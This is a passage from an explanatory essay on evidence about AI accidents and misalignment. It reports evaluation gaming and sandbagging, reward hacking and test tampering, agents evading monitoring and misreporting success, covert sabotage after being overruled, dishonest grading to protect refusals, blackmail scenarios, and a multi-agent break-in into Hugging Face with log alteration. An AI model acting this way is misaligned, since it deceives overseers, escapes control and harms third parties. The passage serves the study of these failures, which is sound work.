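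| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (forecast) |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the method is useful. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, yet the growth from the first row to the second already suggests serious trouble at 100,000 queries.

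Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of settings. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler statistical method. This matters because underestimates make a model look safer than it is. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions, where its answers may not match what it does.

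The largest set of queries they forecast was at most a thousand times the size of the test set, and they assumed that future queries would come from the same source as the test queries. More important for the continuity claim, they had to name the bad behaviour in advance, and then forecast how often one model would produce it. A developer can learn this way that a rare failure will become a daily one. The method gives no estimate of how a stronger model would fail, or whether a minor failure would grow into a major one.

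Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, came closer to forecasting across models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. They froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results in real use. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 times for a standard set of difficult prompts.

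Exact rates were harder to forecast. Averaged over all 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the rates would stay the same as in the previous model. The largest error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. But they could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, so a failure that happened once in a billion would go unnoticed. To find failures that rare, OpenAI also uses AI agents that alter tasks and environments to try to make a model misbehave, but this method gives no natural estimate of how often the failures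 would occur.

### When models recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, recognises 99% of them, and fails once in every 1,000 runs that it takes to be real. In 30,000 tests, it would take about 300 to be real, and it would have about a 74% chance of passing all of those. The developer would probably see a perfect record and conclude that the model fails at most once in 10,000 runs, when the real rate is ten times higher.

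Current models recognise many tests, and some behave differently when they do. In one of peralice's tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence telling it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* described an earlier experiment on scheming in which a model behaved covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested.

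Anthropic looks for signs that its models recognize a test, both inside the models and in what they write. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its automated audit transcripts. The range for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how these choices changed or whether they made the model look better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the model's awareness of being tested.

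OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. The new model's scores on tests of biological knowledge barely improved, while one outside group found large gains. In his commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's best guess is that the model held back on these tests too. If he is right, developers could underestimate what a model can do as well as what it might choose to do.

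Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, made the most careful comparison of how models respond to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. Unexpectedly, all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

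Much of the gap seems to come from what the models thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the prompt. Telling a model only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

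So recognizing a test does not always make a model look better than it is, and a developer cannot correct the result by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use. According to OpenAI, the models that scored better in Hsu and Arnesen's test still tended to do better in real use. Such a test can therefore help rank models even though its failure rate is wrong, but forecasting catastrophes requires an accurate rate. Replaying real conversations avoids part of the problem. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models suspected a test about as often as they did in real use. The problem returns when models use tools, because simulated tools may give inconsistent answers, which stronger models are better at noticing.

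### What incident databases count

Public databases record what goes wrong outside the laboratory. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, and its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. It held more than 1,000 incidents in September 2025, by Grey and Segerie's count. They include crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring software, leaks of personal data and disinformation campaigns. Many are misuse rather than accidents. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face would count as one incident, the same as a single bad decision about a loan.

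Such a database depends on somebody noticing an event, connecting it with AI and making it public. Companies can keep internal failures to themselves, and journalists prefer striking stories. Near misses rarely appear, although Texas City suggests that they are the most useful warnings. Totals also rise when more people use AI or more reporters write about it. If incidents double while use triples, incidents per use fall by a third, but the database shows only the doubling.

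Zhang and her colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, avoided this problem in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) by starting from a known total of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. They found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of the sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in about another 2%, or roughly 170 sessions each. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Others falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Hardly any of these cases would be reported in a newspaper, but an agent that evades its monitors has got past the same kind of safeguard that would be needed to prevent a catastrophe.

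The record of past AI accidents gives almost no statistical evidence about how likely catastrophes are. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophe" only for harm to around a tenth of the world's population, and no AI incident has come close to that. Human extinction could never appear in the record, because no one would be left to add it. Even if we treat 1,000 incidents without a catastrophe as independent trials, the rule of three still allows a rate of up to three catastrophes per 1,000 incidents. But the incidents are not independent trials of one system, because most involved systems that could not have caused a catastrophe.

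## Whether current models fail at random or towards a wrong goal

We can learn little from past incidents about the probability of a catastrophe, but we can learn how present systems fail. People can guard against a model's errors by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers, but this won't help if it fails the same way every time, because the answers will all agree. The catastrophes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe require a system that keeps pursuing a wrong goal through many steps. If models instead become more erratic as they take on harder tasks, accidents with AGI may look much like today's, with more at stake.

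### Two parts of an error

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) predict that the failures of advanced systems will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In the accompanying blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

To test the idea on current models, they borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

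*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ between attempts at the same question. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

*error incoherence = variance / error*

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. Here is an invented example with two models:

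| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Stronger model | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

The stronger model has a tenth of the error and varies less between attempts. Its incoherence is still three times as high, because its bias has shrunk more than its variance.

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all now well behind the leading systems. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and said how they would respond to situations such as being shut down. Each model attempted most questions at least 30 times.

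The clearest result is that on every task, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent than the shorter ones, although about as accurate. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

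Averaging *E* independent answers divides the variance by *E* and doesn't change the bias, so with three answers the stronger model in the table would have a variance of 0.01 and an incoherence of 0.5. But this works only when a model can try again. If an agent deletes a company's database, averaging can't undo the deletion, even if the agent would have left the database alone in other attempts.

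The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for before they could reach it reliably.

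The remaining evidence on size is a small survey of opinion. One group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This may reflect how people think of large companies more than how AI systems will develop.

### The dispute over "incoherence"

Critics objected first to the measure's name. People normally call an agent incoherent if its actions don't serve any consistent goal, but the measure only captures whether errors repeat between attempts. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question would be perfectly coherent. A poker player who bluffs unpredictably, as good play requires, could score as highly incoherent.

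On the coding tasks, error incoherence can be far from the ordinary meaning of incoherence. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test in a share *p* of attempts. Its error is *1 − p*, its squared bias is *(1 − p)²* and its variance is *p(1 − p)*. Error incoherence is variance divided by error, so on a single pass-or-fail test it equals the pass rate, *p*. A model that passes three times in four scores 0.75, and one that always fails scores 0.

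By the same arithmetic, errors would become more consistent if harder tasks simply lowered the pass rate on every test. The finding that errors are more random on longer tasks is therefore informative, though some readers thought it obvious because harder tasks cause more mistakes.

A more serious objection is that a small network's bias can come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. The fall in bias as networks grow therefore does not show that larger models are less likely to have wrong goals. Critics also pointed out that a scheming model would give the right answers while anyone was measuring it, and that AI companies are training models to pursue long tasks steadily.

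The researchers replied that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if they measure the model in a situation where it chooses to act. They also argued that companies are trying to reduce total error, not change how it divides between bias and variance. In their view, a model with little bias is safer even if its variance is larger, because any unintended goal would differ between copies of the model and over time. They trust measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence.

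The two sides also disagree about how incoherence changes with model size. One critic noted that in the Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The researchers answered that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of their three settings. Those two were the survey and the tiny networks, so the mixed results from real language models seem to deserve more weight.

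The researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They also admitted that they had written the blog post hastily. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues refer to "error incoherence", explain that it is separate from the amount of error, and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. The paper's abstract still says that advanced AI is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently, which is more than the experiments can support.

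Hägele and colleagues themselves state the most important limit on the continuity claim. Bias can arise because a model has not fully learned its training objective or because that objective differs from what its designers wanted, and they believe their tasks contained almost none of the second kind. When the objective is badly specified, as it was for OpenAI's boat in the lagoon, they worry that this second kind would come to dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink. Their work therefore gives some support to the view that today's unreliability will continue on longer tasks, but it does not make the problem of wrong objectives any less serious. They conclude that research on reward hacking has become relatively more important.

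### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking may also matter because it can change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault produces much broader misbehaviour.

Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found the same effect in coding environments the company had used in real training. Models that learned to reward hack there also cooperated with malicious actors, tried to sabotage safety research and pretended to be better aligned than they were.

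Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it 103 programming problems whose deliberately incorrect tests rewarded cheating, and hinted at ways to cheat. They then measured misalignment in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for a legal violation and gain a larger role. An automated auditor also ran conversations designed to draw out deception and other misconduct.

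Misalignment rose at about the same time as cheating in each run where the model learned to cheat, with no such rise in the other runs. The five runs that ended in cheating scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure in which higher is worse.

The researchers prevented the spread with a simple change to the training prompt, telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this case. This technique is called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same on misalignment as models that had not learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found this to be the most reliable remedy they tried.

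Jose and Stastny then tested whether they could protect a model in advance, without changing the later training prompts. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that portrayed reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when people argued against it. Yet after it learned to cheat, its combined score was between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than in any of the runs without the documents. Some of the misalignment, mainly in the blackmail scenario, appeared before it learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded that scenario.

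The documents may have failed because the model already associated cheating with bad conduct in general. When the researchers used other documents to link reward hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning, the model did pick up that style after it learned to cheat. They warn that they used one model and one set of problems, and that a larger or better collection of documents might work.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives some support to the idea of an existing association. It reports that using reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers in narrow subjects led to broader misalignment. A reward is a single number that carries little information, so the paper suggests that training may draw on a representation of misalignment already in the model. The effect was stronger in models without safety training.

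The effect varies in strength between experiments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, built an open version of the Anthropic experiment. One reader noted that the misalignment rates in this version were low on every test except the one about framing a colleague, and that the margins of error were fairly wide. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so whether the technique works may depend on the model or the training environment.

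These experiments support a link between present accidents and graver ones that differ in kind. Blackmail, for example, is not a larger version of cheating on a programming test. Models trained with and without inoculation prompting both learned to cheat, but only those trained without it became more broadly misaligned, so measuring only how much the models cheated would have missed the difference.

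The link does give researchers a good reason to start with reward hacking. If developers close the loopholes in their tests, the model is less likely to learn to cheat, and so less likely to develop the broader misalignment. When Jose and Stastny trained the model on a corrected set of problems, it did not become misaligned. But developers have to find the loopholes first, and the results with the documents show that a remedy can seem to work when developers question the model, then fail when they train it further.

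### Deliberate misbehaviour in simulated workplaces

Anthropic's latest tests of AI agents provide more direct evidence of purposeful failures. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in simulated jobs and looked for serious misbehaviour. When they found a striking case, they repeated the scenario, usually 20 times for each model, and had another model classify the results.

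In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company. It objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, and the project's leader overruled it. The model reasoned that open resistance would fail, so it secretly altered the experiment to have no effect and then reported success. It admitted this only after the leader asked detailed questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once, and the other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs, but told the team each time.

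These results illustrate why error incoherence is a weak measure of purpose. If covert interference counts as a failed test, Kimi K2.6 passed 19 times out of 20, so its error incoherence is 0.95. By the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 0.45. But concealment within a single run can take planning and several coordinated steps, so a failure can be highly directed even when it is rare.

Some of the other failures fit the hot mess description better. In a simulated fraud, a company founder asked an agent to help him close his business while hiding a payment to himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to mislead the investors, and in at least one it warned them from the founder's laptop after he told it to stop. Helping the founder is also closer to misuse than to an accident, since he wanted the harm.

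The strongest evidence of a consistent purpose comes from an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues had models grade other models. Each grader read about a Claude model that had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The grader had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no. The researchers changed only what they told the grader about how they would use its answer.

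When told that a "no" would help to train future models out of refusals like the one it was grading, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time. When told that cases marked "yes" would serve as examples of what to avoid, which would strengthen such refusals in future models, its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% between the same two conditions. Random mistakes would not depend on the stated consequences of the answer. In their written reasoning, some graders acknowledged that the model had refused and then explained that a truthful label would lead to bad training.

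Clearer instructions reduced errors. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, but in about three quarters of cases the model then gave no usable label, mostly because it declined to choose. In a separate test with the original definition and an explicit option to decline, Claude graders declined most of the time but still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases.

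In a fourth scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 got around a restriction less directly. It believed that its company was about to publish a misleading safety result, but its managers told it to drop the matter and its attempts to contact outsiders failed. It then gave evidence and practical help to a hesitant employee, who raised the issue outside the company. Across 260 runs with 13 models, there were only nine cases of a model disclosing confidential information itself.

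These rates don't measure how often such failures happen in real use. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models. Their grading test used refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as important, so it cannot show that other companies' models grade more honestly. In 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether its suspicion affected its behaviour.

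The tests weaken one argument against the continuity claim, which is that deception of overseers has no small version to study. Current models already deceive people in simulations, and researchers can change the conditions to see what reduces the deception. But the cause looks different from the fault in the boat race, where the score rewarded hitting targets. The graders acted dishonestly to protect refusals that many people would approve of. Their designers wanted both good moral judgement and honest reports, and the two came into conflict.

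Lynch and colleagues point out that two failures could combine if one agent sabotages a training run and a second agent, which shares its objections, approves the work. People who relied on the second agent would then get no warning. The researchers saw the two failures separately, in different models and experiments.

### Incidents that users posted

Simulations cannot show whether models behave this way in ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for evidence in transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They report 698 separate incidents related to scheming from 183,420 posts.

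The researchers selected those posts from about 3.4 million that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model removed clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one scored the rest from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of the evidence. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged reports of the same event.

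Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the minimum score of 5, which can mean partial evidence or minor misbehaviour. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. The label "scheming-related" also covers much more than scheming, since an incident can qualify if a model disobeys its user without hiding anything. The scoring model agreed well with two human experts on a sample of 52 posts, but nobody checked every incident against the original system's records.

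In the highest-scoring case, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him personally. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not explicitly ask for anything like this. In other reported cases, an agent took over another agent's account after losing its own access, and a model pretended to be another model for seven hours.

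Monthly incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. That suggests the increase was not just more talk about scheming. But several new coding agents came out during the same months, and people may have given agents more work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no count of all the tasks agents carried out, so, as with the AI Incident Database, a higher total does not show a higher rate.

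The sample is also skewed towards people who use X and understand what an agent has done. Some screenshots may be fake or leave out the instructions that caused the behaviour. The true number of incidents is probably higher, though the rate in ordinary use could still be low.

The most harmful incidents were generally not the clearest examples of scheming. One coding agent misread a request to clear a cache and erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. Another deleted a production system that held two and a half years of student work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that misunderstanding may explain such cases better than a hidden goal. This explanation fits the comparison with industrial accidents, and it means that an agent can already do serious damage by misunderstanding its instructions, without having a goal that conflicts with its user's.

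Their data therefore support the continuity claim best for the failures that least resemble scheming. An agent that misreads an instruction could do far more harm if it controlled a power grid, even if the failure were otherwise the same. The agent that took over another's account is a better guide to the risks that worry Yudkowsky, because it got around a deliberately imposed restriction. A transcript can show that it did so, but not whether it was pursuing its own aim or was simply bad at following instructions.

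## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and how it was read

Screenshots that users post seldom contain enough of an agent's reasoning to explain why it broke a rule. The records of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, are much fuller. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, gave three outside researchers six days on its premises. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. For their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, as well as the messages the agents had sent one another.

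### From an impossible task to a break-in

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task names a software flaw that the agent has to use to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the flaws can't be used this way, so the agent can't complete those tasks as instructed. ExploitGym's creators didn't intend this, but they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

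The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to released models because it wanted to measure what the models could do. On 8 July, an agent that had found its task impossible left a request for help on an internal system shared with other agents. They answered, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One long-running agent became a coordinator and gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

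The agents also regained access to the internet, where one found exposed Hugging Face login credentials on 10 July. The next day, the group broke into the company's servers. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not mean to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

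Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day. Some treated this as a technical fault and waited for their access to return. Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

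### A check that did not exist

Early reports gave a simple motive for the attack, which was to cheat on a test. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, wrote that the models had decided to cheat by breaking into a company that held the answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* also described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, recalled that she had believed this too when she began the investigation.

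The agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task within hours of starting to communicate. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to think the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their joint work then went into fooling or tampering with the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find records showing how the scorer worked.

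Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 of the attackers that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned learning about the scorer or gaining access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or other agents' records. The classifier labelled the scorer as the main motive in around 60% of cases and solutions or records in around 30%. So the early account was partly right but had the emphasis wrong. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

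OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent found its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the attack did not improve their scores.

This differs from the case of the boat that circled in a lagoon, where the agent exploited points that the game really gave. The OpenAI agents acted on a false belief about how OpenAI would score them, so an engineer who inspected only the scorer would have found no reason for them to attack Hugging Face. The reward may have been at fault earlier, during training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found agents increasingly searching for hidden files and evaluation code, which training had reinforced. Bad rewards may therefore explain the agents' habit of looking for ways to cheat, while their beliefs explain why they attacked Hugging Face.

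Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the group could learn about the scorer. Other agents pressed them to go ahead. An agent that only maximised its own score would have refused unless it had nothing to lose. Several of the volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing a flag they were not supposed to have. But many other agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication generalised from training in which it had deliberately taught agents to work together.

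### Knowing it was out of bounds

The instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond this. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the 10 to 30 transcripts the investigators checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was part of the task.

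A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first dropped the idea. Such restraint rarely made much difference, and it led no agent to warn a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so.

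At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain altered entries. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to alter a record, their target was always the automated scorer. The agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. But the investigators found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive people. For instance, one agent gave malicious code a dull description to make it look harmless to Hugging Face.

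This is only slightly reassuring. An accident investigator reads the same transcripts as a scorer would, so a false entry can mislead them whoever it was meant for. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself joined the attack, to read the transcripts, some of which were millions of tokens long. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

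### How people read it

OpenAI named reward hacking as a primary driver of the intrusion and used the boat race to illustrate its report. On this reading, a familiar fault appeared in a far more capable system, as the continuity claim predicts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested how training could have encouraged this behavior. In a September essay quoted in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, he writes that a grader that misses cheating rewards it like any other success, which makes the same methods more likely next time.

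Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written for Astral Codex Ten before the investigation, called the intrusion a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators did not intend. He compared it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. Many people had come to think this story was obsolete, because language models seemed to imitate people and have no goals of their own. Alexander replied that companies now also train models to complete long tasks, which gives them goals such as succeeding at the task and gaining abilities that help with tasks in general. The transcripts later gave his view some support, as 66 of the 100 attackers whose reasoning the investigators classified showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials.

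Alexander also listed mitigating factors. The test was about hacking, so it naturally suggested hacking, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards and may have built the test environment badly. He also noted Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies AI risk, did not think this was the kind of failure people fear most. He told Nolan that the models had pursued their assigned goal in an unexpected way, not deviated from it. He saw no sign of scheming or attempts to mislead users. He said the greater worry is a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another.

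He was speaking five weeks before the investigators published, and their findings only partly support him. Some agents did drift from their assigned goal. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, and others sacrificed their own tasks for the group. His point about scheming has held up better, because the transcripts contain little evidence that agents were hiding aims to pursue later. Most of the deception was meant to pass the current test, and the agents discussed it openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read. However, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, counts scheming among the behaviours in this and several similar incidents.

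In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the intrusion a systems problem more than an alignment problem. He dislikes accounts that describe the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing, and would prefer something closer to a crash investigator's report. Better isolation would have prevented this attack, but the agents would still have tried to get out, like the earlier OpenAI model that posted its result on GitHub.

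The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concentrates on how the agents influenced one another. In one example from OpenAI, an agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but recognised that nobody had asked it to attack a real company and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorisation to continue. Neither agent had authority to approve the attack, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

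The intrusion is therefore good evidence that present accidents and more serious ones can have the same causes. Reward hacking and impossible tasks were already familiar, and even the unauthorised communication had a smaller precedent. On 12 May, an agent in training had left a note asking others for a missing file. But the step from a note to an attack by 700 agents depended on how many agents were running at once, which safety tests of single agents do not measure. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that people have since found another message board used by OpenAI agents. He expects more capable agents to find more ways of communicating.

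Redwood Research suggests a more direct connection between present accidents and catastrophe. Agents that coordinate without permission now could leave behind a lasting foothold inside an AI company, or ideas that spread to later models, and a more dangerous system could use either. The accident would then help cause the catastrophe as well as being a smaller example of it.

Cotra thinks the intrusion was more than halfway from the reward hacking known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is a personal impression, and nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. She also thinks there may not be another warning before it is too late, because she expects capabilities to advance extremely fast.

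### Whether the warnings changed anything

The case for learning from present accidents assumes that developers respond to them. OpenAI had some clear warnings before July. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, agents overloaded a shared system, and it failed. The leaders who handled the outage did not realise that the agents had been using the system to communicate. The security team closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the system, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were messaging one another again.

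OpenAI had repaired the system without dealing with the reasons the agents had misused it. It made a similar misjudgement about the intrusion. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

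OpenAI also had safeguards it was not using. It monitored its agents' reasoning during many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Uber's managers could likewise check on the operators of their test cars but rarely did.

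The intrusion drew a much larger response than the outage. OpenAI quarantined the research model. In August, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release and moved staff to security and alignment work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI says these measures caused significant costs and delays.

OpenAI also now requires that the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever it trains them by reinforcement learning with tools or tests them with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is isolating model-written code more strictly and setting clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve restarting it. To address the original cause more directly, it is also expanding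 the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

In late September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). This is better evidence of changed conduct than the August pause, because a company that has just broken into another firm's servers is under pressure to pause regardless of its views on safety.

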